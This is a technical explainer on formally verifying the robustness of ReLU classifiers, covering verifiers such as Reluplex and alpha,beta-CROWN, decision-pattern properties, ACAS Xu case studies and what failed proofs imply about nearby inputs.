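# Provable robustness regions and the counterexamples that bound them

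## What does it mean to prove a region robust?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some set. Much of the interest in it comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs very close to a correctly labelled one that should get the same label but don't. Testing can find such inputs, but it covers only the ones somebody tries. If each pixel in a small greyscale picture of 784 pixels can stay the same or move one step lighter or darker, there are already 3^784 possible pictures, a number with 375 digits.

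A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network gives the same label to every input in a set, checking the whole set at once. If it proves that the network does, the set is a robustness region. Otherwise, it may return a counterexample, which is an input from the set that gets a different label, or it may give no answer. A counterexample from a small region closely resembles an adversarial example, but whether it is one depends on the exact property the verifier was trying to prove.

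### Scores, labels and distances

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and computes one score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. Layers of neurons compute the scores from the input. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values it receives, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns max(0, z). For example, it returns 3 when z is 3 (the neuron is on) and 0 when z is −2 (the neuron is off).

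A toy network from *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) by Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues has one input x, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B:

h1 = max(0, x − 1), h2 = max(0, 2x + 1)

score A = 2·h1 + h2 + 1, score B = −h1 + h2 + 2

At x = 0 the neurons output 0 and 1, the scores are 2 and 3, and the label is B. At x = 2 the neurons output 1 and 5, the scores are 8 and 6, and the label is A.

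Saying that two inputs are "close" requires a way to measure distance. Suppose one pixel changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4. The L1, or Manhattan, distance adds the changes and gives 0.7. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, 0.4. The choice matters more for inputs with more pixels. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. Verification work commonly uses L-infinity, where the region around an input is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each number.

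### A proof is a search that comes up empty

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network locally robust at an input x if every x' within a chosen L-infinity distance r of x gets the same label as x. The definition carries over to other distances. In the toy network, take x = 0 and r = 1. The first neuron is off throughout, so the scores are h2 + 1 and h2 + 2, and B wins by exactly 1 everywhere. With r = 2 the property fails, because x' = 2 gets label A. (The label actually changes at 4/3; finding the largest radius that still admits a proof is a problem of its own.)

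This definition uses only the network's own labels, so a network that labels every picture in the region a frog is robust there, whether or not the pictures show frogs. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this by assuming that the user picks a region in which people would see the same thing in every picture. Anderson and colleagues state the property more generally, for any region paired with a label, and the region need not be centred on a particular input.

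To prove a statement about every x', a verifier works with its negation. Robustness says

for all x' in the region, label(x') = label(x),

and the negation says

there is some x' in the region with label(x') ≠ label(x).

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the second form as the one verifiers solve in practice. The solver receives the limits of the region, the equations of the network, and the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the expected one. If no input meets all of these conditions, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the region robust. If some input does, the solver returns "satisfiable" and a solution containing that input, which anyone can check by running the network on it once and looking at the label.

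The vocabulary can be confusing at first, because "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, follows the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification file describes a counterexample, and that a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description.

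Katz and colleagues tried this on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks choose between advisories such as "strong left" and "clear of conflict". (In these networks the lowest score wins.) They took arbitrary inputs to one network and asked about five radii around each. Two of the inputs behaved as follows:

| Radius | First input | Fifth input |
|---|---|---|
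| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 s | proof, 14,560 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 s | proof, 4,344 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 s | proof, 1,331 s |
| 0.025 | proof, 609 s | proof, 221 s |
| 0.01 | proof, 57 s | proof, 6 s |

Enlarging the fifth input's radius tenfold took the proof from six seconds to four hours.

### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack searches for the same x' by optimisation. The margin is the expected label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the region, steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moves back into the region if the step left it, and repeats. A point in the region with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample. PGD is fast, and a counterexample it finds is as conclusive as one from a verifier.

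An attack can fail even when the region contains a counterexample. In the toy network, the margin of B over A is 1 − 3·h1, which is flat for every x below 1. An attack on the region from −2 to 2 that starts at 0.5 has no slope to follow, so it stays there and never reaches the counterexample at 2. Restarting from other points helps here, because the margin falls toward the counterexample over a quarter of the region.

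Even a strong attack can miss a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted 260 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They trained each network to mislabel the planted points by a thin margin and to correctly label the points that attacks reached during training. They then attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a bundle of several attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the planted points. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input with the right label, inside regions of radius 0.5 and 0.2. The experiment shows that a strong attack's failure to find a counterexample does not prove a region robust. It does not estimate how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues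 built these networks to defeat attacks.

### Splitting on neurons

The bend in the ReLU makes the verifier's question hard. If every neuron is fixed as on or off, the bends disappear. The scores are then linear functions of the input and the conditions are linear inequalities, so linear programming can quickly decide whether a solution exists. A complete verifier, one that always reaches a yes or no given enough time, can therefore work by cases. For each neuron, either z is at least 0 and the output is z, or z is at most 0 and the output is 0.

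A second example from Anderson and colleagues has two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = max(0, x1 − 3·x2 + 1), h2 = max(0, 3·x2 + 1)

score A = h1 + 1.1·h2 − 3, score B = −h1 + h2 + 1.2

The proof must show that B wins everywhere in the square. The second neuron's sum lies between 1 and 4, so that neuron is always on and needs no split. The first neuron's sum ranges from −2 to 2, so it can be on or off, and the proof must cover both cases. When it is off, B's margin is 4.1 − 0.3·x2, which is at least 3.8. When it is on, the margin is 2.1 − 2·x1 + 5.7·x2, which is smallest at the corner (1, 0), where it equals 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

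Checking every combination of neuron states is easy for two neurons, but each ACAS Xu network has 300, which gives 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by temporarily letting a neuron's input and output disagree. It repairs these disagreements one at a time and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of values each neuron can take. A range that stays on one side of zero fixes the neuron's state without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to fix the states of the rest. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each one within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three, and the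 general-purpose logic solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem, with linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. The easy part is showing that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, because running the network once checks a counterexample.

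For the other half they turned 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three terms with "or". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

This is 0 when all three terms are 0 and 1 otherwise. The ReLU keeps a clause with two true terms from counting twice. The negation of x is 1 − x. The outputs of all the clauses add up to the number of clauses only when every clause is true, so some input reaches that total if and only if the formula has a solution.

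The argument still has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1, which a network can also take. The construction Katz and colleagues give for this fails to exclude 0.5, but the fix is short. For x from 0 to 1, the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero for each input leaves only the values for false and true.

A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and every known method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Networks trained for a purpose can be much easier to verify than that worst case. In their tests of ten ACAS Xu properties, Katz and colleagues report average nesting depths of at most 69 splits, in networks of 300 neurons.

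### Bounds, "unknown" and spurious counterexamples

An incomplete verifier skips the splitting and replaces the network with an over-approximation, a simpler object whose possible outputs include all the real ones and usually some that never occur. If none of these outputs breaks the property, the real network cannot break it either. If some do, the result is "unknown", because the real network may never produce them. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this using a lower bound on the margin: a positive bound proves the property, while a negative one leaves the sign of the true minimum undetermined.

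The square example shows how this happens. The over-approximation that needs the least computation records an interval for each neuron, here 0 to 2 for h1 and 1 to 4 for h2, and treats the two as independent. Its worst case is h1 = 2 with h2 = 4, which gives A a score of 3.4 and B a score of 3.2. This counterexample is spurious because h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 0), where h2 is 1. On that input, the real network scores B above A, 0.2 to 0.1.

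Linear bounds account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same input, x2, which interval bounds do not. For an undecided neuron whose sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives h1 ≤ (z + 2)/2, and substituting that into the margin shows that the margin is at least 1.1 − x1 + 2.7·x2. The minimum of this expression over the region is 0.1, so the linear bound proves robustness without the split.

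Bounds get looser with depth, though. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals at some hidden neurons of networks trained on handwritten digits. The final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network, but by 750 to 790 in a six-layer one, which is far too much to prove anything useful. Computing linear bounds for each neuron separately also limits how tight they can be. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) bounded a few chosen neurons jointly, and their version of the Marabou verifier solved 49% more queries than the base version.

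### Branch and bound

Current complete verifiers combine the two ideas. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, first computes a linear bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If not, the program picks an undecided neuron, divides the region into the part where the neuron is on and the part where it is off, and bounds each part separately. It keeps splitting any part whose bound is not positive. Each part corresponds to a decision pattern, which is a list of neurons fixed on or off. Decision patterns are also useful for proposing regions. When a part has no undecided neurons left, the problem there is linear and the answer is exact, apart from rounding errors.

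The β in the name is an adjustable weight that lets the method use the conditions added by splits. Earlier fast bounding methods could not use them. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, such a method bounds x − y between −2 and 2, even after a split adds the condition x ≥ y, which rules out negative values. Wang and colleagues add each split condition to the bound as a penalty term weighted by β. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can search freely for the tightest. The method runs well on graphics processors, and it made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions that solve a linear program for every part.

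SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, gives some idea of how much splitting helps. It runs a PGD attack, tries linear bounds if the attack fails, and answers "unknown" if the bounds fail too. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 counterexamples against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but with only 544 proofs against 1,982. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and on fewer of the benchmarks. Even so, a plain attack found most of the counterexamples, so heavier methods like splitting seem to matter mainly for proofs.

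A complete verifier can also run out of time. The same competition report describes a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, all trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the verifier timed out on 2,994, leaving those regions with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

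## How are candidate input properties obtained?

A box around an input is easy to state, but the user chooses its centre and radius without looking at the network. Gopinath, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Invariants in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the region from the network itself. They run an input through it, record which neurons are on or off, and check whether every input with the same on/off pattern gets the same label. If so, they drop as many of the recorded states as they can while still proving that all matching inputs get that label.

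The idea comes from the analysis of ordinary programs, where inputs that take the same branch at every "if" run through the same code. A ReLU is also a branch, so inputs that activate the same neurons go through the same arithmetic.

### Patterns and signatures

A decision pattern lists neurons as on or off, and any neuron it does not list is free. An input X satisfies the pattern when N(X) > 0 for every neuron N listed as on and N(X) = 0 for every neuron N listed as off. The support of a pattern is the number of known inputs that satisfy it, usually counted on the training data. The activation signature of an input is the pattern that lists every neuron in the network with its state on that input.

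Gopinath and colleagues explain their method on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two classes:

N11 = max(0, x1 − x2), N12 = max(0, x1 + x2)

N21 = max(0, 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12), N22 = max(0, −0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12)

y1 = N21 − N22, y2 = N22 − N21

At the input (1, −1), the first layer gives N11 = 2 and N12 = 0. The second layer gives N21 = 1 and N22 = 0, because the sum for N22 is −1. The scores are 1 and −1, so the label is 1. The activation signature is {N11 on, N12 off, N21 on, N22 off}.

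### Why closed patterns give convex sets

A pattern is closed if, for every neuron it fixes, it also fixes all the neurons that feed into it, directly or through other layers. An activation signature is always closed because it fixes every neuron. The pattern {N11 on, N12 off} is also closed, since only the inputs feed those two neurons. The pattern {N21 on} is not closed, because it doesn't fix N11 and N12, which feed N21.

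The main theorem of the 2019 work is that the inputs satisfying a closed pattern form a convex set, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Each fixed neuron contributes one linear inequality in the inputs, and the set consists of the inputs that satisfy all these inequalities.

The proof goes up through the layers. The claim is that for every neuron N in a closed pattern there are fixed weights W and a constant b such that

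N(X) = max(0, W·X + b) for every X that satisfies the pattern.

For a neuron in the first layer, this is the definition of a ReLU neuron. For a neuron in a later layer, the proof assumes the claim holds for all the layers below. The neuron computes max(0, w1·N1(X) + … + wp·Np(X) + b), where N1 to Np are the neurons that feed it. The pattern is closed, so it fixes each of these as on or off. If Ni is off, it contributes zero. If Ni is on, its output is positive and so equals Wi·X + bi. A weighted sum of linear functions is linear, so the expression inside the max is linear in X, and the claim holds for this layer too.

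A neuron listed as on therefore requires W·X + b > 0, and a neuron listed as off requires W·X + b ≤ 0. Conversely, an input that meets all these inequalities satisfies the pattern, by the same argument from the first layer upward. Each inequality cuts the input space along a flat surface and keeps one side. The region left after any number of such cuts is convex.

For the signature of (1, −1), the four inequalities are

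x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0, 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 > 0, −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 0.

The last two add nothing to the first. The set is a wedge with its point at the origin, opening downward.

The theorem fails without closure. N22 is off at (2, 1) and (−2, 1), but it is on at (0, 1), halfway between them, with an output of 0.1. The set of inputs with N22 off is therefore not convex.

The same linearity is widely used. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), which concerns networks that certify the safety of control systems, builds on it but counts a neuron whose sum is exactly zero as both on and off, so neighbouring regions share their edges. Gopinath and colleagues count such a neuron as off.

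The scores are also linear within a full signature, so "class 1 has the highest score" can be written as a few more linear inequalities. Adding them to the signature gives a convex set on which the label is certain. Every input therefore has at least one input property for its label, without a separate proof, but this property may cover little besides the input itself.

### Iterative relaxation

Gopinath and colleagues obtain a larger region by starting from the signature and removing conditions, which they call iterative relaxation. At each step, a verifier (Reluplex in their experiments) searches for an input that satisfies the remaining conditions but gets a different label. If it finds such a counterexample ("sat" in their printed algorithm), the conditions can't be removed in that step.

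The algorithm first tests the full signature. If it finds a counterexample, it returns the signature together with the extra inequalities for the label, and stops. This can happen even in the small one-input network from the previous section, where both neurons are on for every x above 1, yet x = 2 gets label A and x = 1.2 gets label B. For x > 1, score A exceeds score B by 3x − 4, so the algorithm would return "x > 1 and 3x > 4", which simplifies to x > 4/3.

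If the signature passes, the algorithm frees all the neurons in the last hidden layer and tests again. It continues backwards, one layer at a time, until freeing a layer allows a counterexample. The algorithm restores the states of this layer, called the critical layer, and then tries to free its neurons one by one, keeping each change that allows no counterexample.

Starting from (1, −1), the run goes as follows:

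| Pattern tested | Inputs allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N11 on, N12 off, N21 on, N22 off | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | no counterexample |
| N11 on, N12 off | the same | no counterexample, so layer 2 stays free |
| no conditions | all | (1, 1) gets label 2, so layer 1 is critical |
| N12 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (−1, 0) gives a tie at 0, so N11 must stay |
| N11 on | x1 > x2 | (5.5, 4.5) gets label 2, so N12 must stay |

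The tie counts as a counterexample because the property requires y1 to be strictly greater than y2. The final pattern is {N11 on, N12 off}. It allows the same inputs as the signature, with half the conditions. In a larger network, the dropped conditions usually exclude some inputs, so dropping them makes the region grow.

The procedure calls the verifier once for the signature, at most once for each hidden layer, and at most once for each neuron in the critical layer. Gopinath and colleagues give the bound as n + m, where n is the number of layers and m is the number of neurons in the widest one. The toy network has four layers, counting the input and output, so the bound is 6 calls, and the run above used 5.

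The result is minimal, meaning that no closed pattern with fewer of the same conditions implies the label. Freeing a neuron can only add inputs to the set, so if freeing N11 lets in a counterexample, that counterexample will remain after other neurons are freed, and the algorithm never has to try N11 again. It also cannot drop a neuron from a layer before the critical one. In a fully connected network, such a neuron feeds the whole critical layer, so a closed pattern without it would also have to omit that layer, and the algorithm has already found a counterexample with that layer omitted.

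A minimal property is not necessarily the widest one. In the toy network, the inputs with label 1 fill a wedge of about 158 degrees. {N11 on, N12 off} covers 90 degrees of it, and N12 is on in the rest. Relaxation from (1, −1) can drop the condition on N12 but cannot reverse it, and dropping it lets in a counterexample. Starting from (1, 0), the algorithm ends at {N11 on, N12 on, N21 on}, which covers the other 68 degrees.

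The result also depends on the order of the tests. If either of two neurons is enough to guarantee the label, the algorithm frees whichever it tries first and keeps the other, and the two choices may leave regions of very different sizes. Finding the pattern with the fewest conditions could require checking a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for small patterns by other means, including adversarial examples, in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*.

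### Patterns at a single layer

A layer property need not be closed. It fixes the on/off states of neurons in only one hidden layer and still implies a label. In the toy network, {N21 on} is a layer property for label 1. If N21 is on, then 0.5·N11 is greater than 0.2·N12, which makes the sum for N22 zero or less, so y1 is positive and y2 is negative.

Describing this set in terms of the inputs requires going through the possible states of the neurons below. With N11 on and N12 off, N21 is always on, which gives the 90-degree wedge. With both on, the condition on N21 gives the 68-degree wedge. With N11 off, N21 can't be on. So the layer property is a union of two input properties. In general, if k neurons feed the layer, a layer property can consist of up to 2^k convex pieces.

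Layer properties can cover more inputs because two pictures of the same digit, with strokes in different places, may have different states in the early layers but the same states in a later one. However, {N21 on} covers every input with label 1 because it is little more than another way of writing y1 > 0. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a pattern in a layer too close to the output may cover every input with the label, which makes it uninteresting.

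### Learning candidates with a decision tree

Iterative relaxation needs a verifier at every step. Another method in the 2019 work needs less computation because it learns candidates from data first and uses the verifier only at the end. It runs many inputs through the network and records the label and the states of one layer's neurons for each. It then trains a decision tree, a standard classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the label from those states. Each test checks whether a certain neuron is on, so each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a decision pattern.

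Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs to a variant of the toy network, in which N11 and N12 compute max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, −x1 − x2):

| Input | N11 | N12 | Label 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | on | off | yes |
| (−1, −1) | off | on | no |
| (−3, 5) | on | off | yes |
| (−2, −2) | off | on | no |
| (2, 2) | on | off | yes |

The candidate for label 1 is {N11 on, N12 off}. Checking one neuron would be enough here, since the two are always in opposite states. The inputs (1, 1) and (−3, 5) have the same on/off pattern, even though they are so far apart that a small box around either one would miss the other.

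A path is pure if all the training inputs that follow it have the same label. The method discards impure paths, sorts the rest by support, and passes them to the verifier. It can collect candidates for all classes at once from a single tree trained to predict the label itself.

Purity is measured only on the data, so a pure leaf can yield a property that fails on other inputs. Suppose the tree for the original toy network is trained on only (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). N11 is on for the first two, which have label 1, and off for the last, which has label 2. The tree would yield {N11 on} as a candidate for label 1, and the verifier would refute it with an input such as (5.5, 4.5).

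When the proof fails, the method narrows the candidate in up to two steps. It first adds every neuron in the layer that has the same state on all the supporting inputs. In the example, this adds nothing because N12 is off at (1, −1) and on at (1, 0). If the proof still fails, the method picks one supporting input and fixes every neuron in the layer to its state on that input. Picking (1, −1) gives {N11 on, N12 off}, which the verifier can prove. If this proof also fails, the method discards the candidate.

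Gopinath and colleagues made these checks faster by verifying only the part of the network from the chosen layer to the output. A proof on the shortened network covers all real inputs, since each produces some set of values at that layer. A counterexample is weaker evidence because it consists of neuron values that perhaps no input can produce.

Some uses of a candidate property don't require it to be proved. In one experiment, Gopinath and colleagues used patterns at an early layer of a digit classifier with eight hidden layers to save computation. When an image satisfied a pattern, the program skipped the remaining layers and returned the label. Using patterns that were at least 98% accurate on 5,000 validation images cut running time by 22% and reduced accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Because these patterns had not been proved, none of them gives a robustness region.

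The decision-tree method is the one its developers took further. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that can also compare a neuron's value with thresholds other than zero. When the tool tries to prove a rule, it limits each input and each neuron in the layer to the range found among the supporting inputs, so the proof covers less than the rule as stated. On a digit classifier, the tool took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 with a support of 4,332. However, the rule concerns the ten neurons of the last layer, one for each digit, and it requires a value above 2,202.6 for 5 and values below that for every other digit except 9. The condition therefore already ensures that 5 scores higher than every digit except 9, which is most of what the tool had to prove.

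A rule at the previous layer, meant to guarantee the digit 2, was much harder to prove. It had conditions on 15 of that layer's 32 neurons and a support of 917. In 20 minutes the tool ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three. About 5% of the held-out images that satisfied the rule were not correctly labelled 2, although the rule had been perfect on the training images.

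### Results on handwritten digits

The 2019 experiments used two test cases common in this field. One is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Gopinath and colleagues trained a very small network on it, with 10 layers of 10 neurons, and used iterative relaxation to extract 22 input properties, which took an average of 2.5 hours each.

The supports ranged from 1 to 3,904, and half of them were below 20. A property for the digit 9 had to fix all 100 neurons and covered one known image. The property with the largest support, for the digit 6, fixed only 11 neurons, which were the whole first layer and one in the second. A property for the digit 2 fixed the same 11 neurons in different states but had a support of only 4, so the number of conditions is a poor guide to the size of the region.

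Eight layer properties did better, with supports from 3,075 to 19,962, and their proofs took three minutes on average. The two largest supports, 19,962 for the digit 0 and 18,735 for the digit 1, are hard to interpret. MNIST contains only about 7,000 pictures of each digit, so these counts must include pictures from outside the standard set or many other digits that the network labels 0 or 1. Without those two, the best layer property has a support of 5,333, not so far above the best input property. The difference is clearer at the low end, where no layer property covers only a handful of images.

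### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

The other test case is ACAS Xu, the drone system on which Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. Katz and colleagues report that the table takes up over 2 GB, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes it as too large for current avionics. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate it, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

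How well the networks approximate the table depends on the measure. The 2018 work found in simulation that the networks performed as well as the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables entry by entry. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those where they call for a turn. A property proved of one of these networks may well not hold for the table.

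Gopinath and colleagues used the decision tree to find patterns in one ACAS Xu network. Their best candidate was for "clear of conflict" at the fifth of six hidden layers, with a support of about 109,000. The best candidates at that layer for the four turn advisories had supports between 120 and 2,133. This fits Boniol and colleagues' description of the "clear of conflict" regions as large and fairly uniform, and the others as narrow and intricate.

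Reluplex proved the large candidate only after both narrowing steps, with all 50 neurons of the layer fixed. The proof took five minutes. The support of 109,000 is for the original pattern, so it overstates what the proof covers.

They then split the known inputs behind the candidate by their states in the layers below. This gave 3,600 closed patterns, with an average of about 30 known inputs in each. Each pattern is an input property for "clear of conflict", and Reluplex proved all of them at about a minute each. The layer pattern may also include closed patterns that no known input falls into, and the proofs do not cover those.

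The patterns can also shorten proofs of safety requirements. One requirement is that the network give "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Checking this directly took Reluplex about 31 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues split the proof into two parts, showing that every input in the region satisfies the layer-5 pattern (2 minutes) and that the narrowed version of the pattern implies the advisory (5 minutes). Together these prove the requirement only if every input in the region also satisfies the narrowed version, which is a stronger condition than the first part shows. For another requirement, on which Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours, a similar decomposition took a little over three hours, but it ran many checks in parallel, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage.

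These times are for verifiers from 2019. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists many ACAS Xu questions that several tools answered in under ten seconds. Those questions concern fixed regions of the input space rather than decision patterns, but a method that spends nearly all its time waiting for a verifier should benefit from a faster one.

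### Boxes inside a property

An input property made up of 250 linear inequalities is precise but too hard for people to read. Gopinath and colleagues therefore look for an under-approximation box, which lies entirely inside the region the property defines and gives each input a lower limit lo and an upper limit hi. Every point in the box satisfies the property, so the network gives them all the same label, and the box needs no further proof.

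Linear programming finds the box. Suppose one of the inequalities is

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b ≤ 0.

Each inequality has to hold at all of the infinitely many points in the box. Its left side is largest at the corner where each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, so it is enough to require the inequality there. Doing this for every inequality gives a linear program whose only variables are the limits. The solver maximises the total width of the box, which is the sum of hi − lo over all the inputs. The limits have to stay within the range of values found among the supporting inputs, and the box has to contain as many of those inputs as possible.

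In the toy network, {N11 on, N12 off} requires x2 − x1 < 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. A box satisfies these conditions everywhere if they hold at its worst corners, which means hi2 < lo1 and hi1 + hi2 ≤ 0. Let both inputs range from −2 to 2. If the box must contain (1, −1), the largest solution has x1 from −1 to 1 and x2 from −2 to −1, excluding the corner (−1, −1), where N11 is off. This box covers half of the triangle where the property holds.

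If the box did not have to contain known inputs, the solver would choose x2 = −2 with x1 running from −2 to 2, which has a greater total width but is only a line. Some of the boxes found for ACAS Xu are flat too. One of them guarantees "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is between 12 and 18.5 km away, almost exactly to one side, and flying in the opposite direction. The distance and both aircraft's speeds have wide ranges, but the angle varies by only about one degree and the relative heading has a single value, −3.14 radians. A flat box is easy to read, but a real aircraft will almost never be exactly in it.

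For images of digits, a box gives a range for every pixel. Sampling random images from the box shows what else the network treats like the original, and the pixels with the narrowest ranges matter most to the property.

Gopinath and colleagues also started from one input and removed its values one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still guaranteed the pattern. For one ACAS Xu input, with the other aircraft about 15 km directly behind and flying nearly the opposite way, the position and heading were enough to guarantee "clear of conflict", regardless of either aircraft's speed. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and that they had not known about it.

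## What does a failed proof reveal about nearby inputs?

A failed proof either produces a counterexample, which is a specific input with a known label, or ends without an answer, which gives no information about any input. The work on decision patterns draws a further conclusion from the counterexample.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the work that introduced these patterns, describes counterexamples to failed candidates as "potential adversarial examples". The argument has three parts:

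1. A counterexample is close, in Euclidean distance, to inputs that get a different label.
2. It is similar to them in meaning, because it follows the same decision pattern.
3. It is therefore a potential adversarial example.

A counterexample is an adversarial example only if it is close to a correctly labelled input. Activating the same neurons as such an input is not enough. A counterexample in a box of radius r around a correctly labelled input meets this condition automatically, because it is within r of the centre. A decision pattern has no centre or radius, so a counterexample that matches the pattern must be separately shown to be close to a correctly labelled input.

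### A counterexample in the toy network

In the toy network with two inputs, {N11 on, N12 off} guarantees label 1. Dropping the condition on N12 leaves the candidate {N11 on}, which allows every input with x1 > x2. This candidate fails at (4, 3), where N11 is 1 and N12 is 7, so N21 is 0 and N22 is 0.2. The scores are −0.2 and 0.2, so the label is 2.

The input (1, −1) has label 1 and also satisfies {N11 on}. The straight line from it to the counterexample consists of the points (1 + 3t, −1 + 4t), with t running from 0 to 1. Along this line N11 = 2 − t and N12 = 7t, which gives

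N21 = max(0, 1 − 1.9t), N22 = max(0, −1 + 1.2t).

Label 1 has the higher score while N21 is positive, up to about (2.58, 1.11). Label 2 has the higher score from about (3.5, 2.33), where N22 turns on. Between these points both neurons are off and both scores are 0, so the labels tie.

Whether a tie counts as a failure depends on the definition. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected label's margin to be strictly positive, so a tie breaks the property. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) also treats a tie as a change of label. Under either definition, a solver could refute {N11 on} with the input (3, 1.67), where label 2 doesn't win. The verifier that Anderson and colleagues built is looser and accepts as a counterexample any input whose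 margin is at most a small positive number δ, so that input may still get the expected label. Running the network on the returned input shows which case it is.

Exact ties are normally rare, but the toy network produces them whenever both of its second-layer neurons are off, which happens on more than a quarter of the plane.

### Halving the line

{N11 on} is a closed pattern, so the inputs that satisfy it form a convex set. The line segment from (1, −1) to (4, 3) therefore satisfies it too, and bisection can find a change of label on that segment. Each step checks the label of the midpoint. If the midpoint has the promised label, it replaces the end with that label. Otherwise, it replaces the other end. This halves the distance between the ends and keeps the promised label at exactly one of them.

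The two inputs are 5 apart in L2. The first midpoint, (2.5, 1), gets label 1, and the next three midpoints are ties. If ties count as failures, four bisection steps narrow the pair to (2.5, 1) and (2.69, 1.25), which are 0.31 apart. Twenty steps bring the two points within 0.000005 of each other.

The search needs a rule for ties. Many programs assign ties to the lower-numbered class, which makes the search end near (3.5, 2.33) instead of (2.58, 1.11). If the label at each end must score strictly higher than any other, this line contains no close pair, because the tied segment is about 1.5 long.

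The same reasoning works for any closed pattern. If the pattern contains an input with the promised label and a counterexample, it also contains two inputs, as close together as desired, only one of which gets the promised label. Only this part of the claim about distance holds in general. However, these are new inputs that the search constructed, and the original input and the counterexample are no closer together than before.

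The result is also weaker than it may sound, because the label has to change somewhere on the line between any two inputs with different labels, whether or not they share a pattern. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would have pairs of nearby inputs with different labels, since its output must change from "3" somewhere between a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8. A closed pattern adds that both inputs in such a pair have the same listed neurons on and off.

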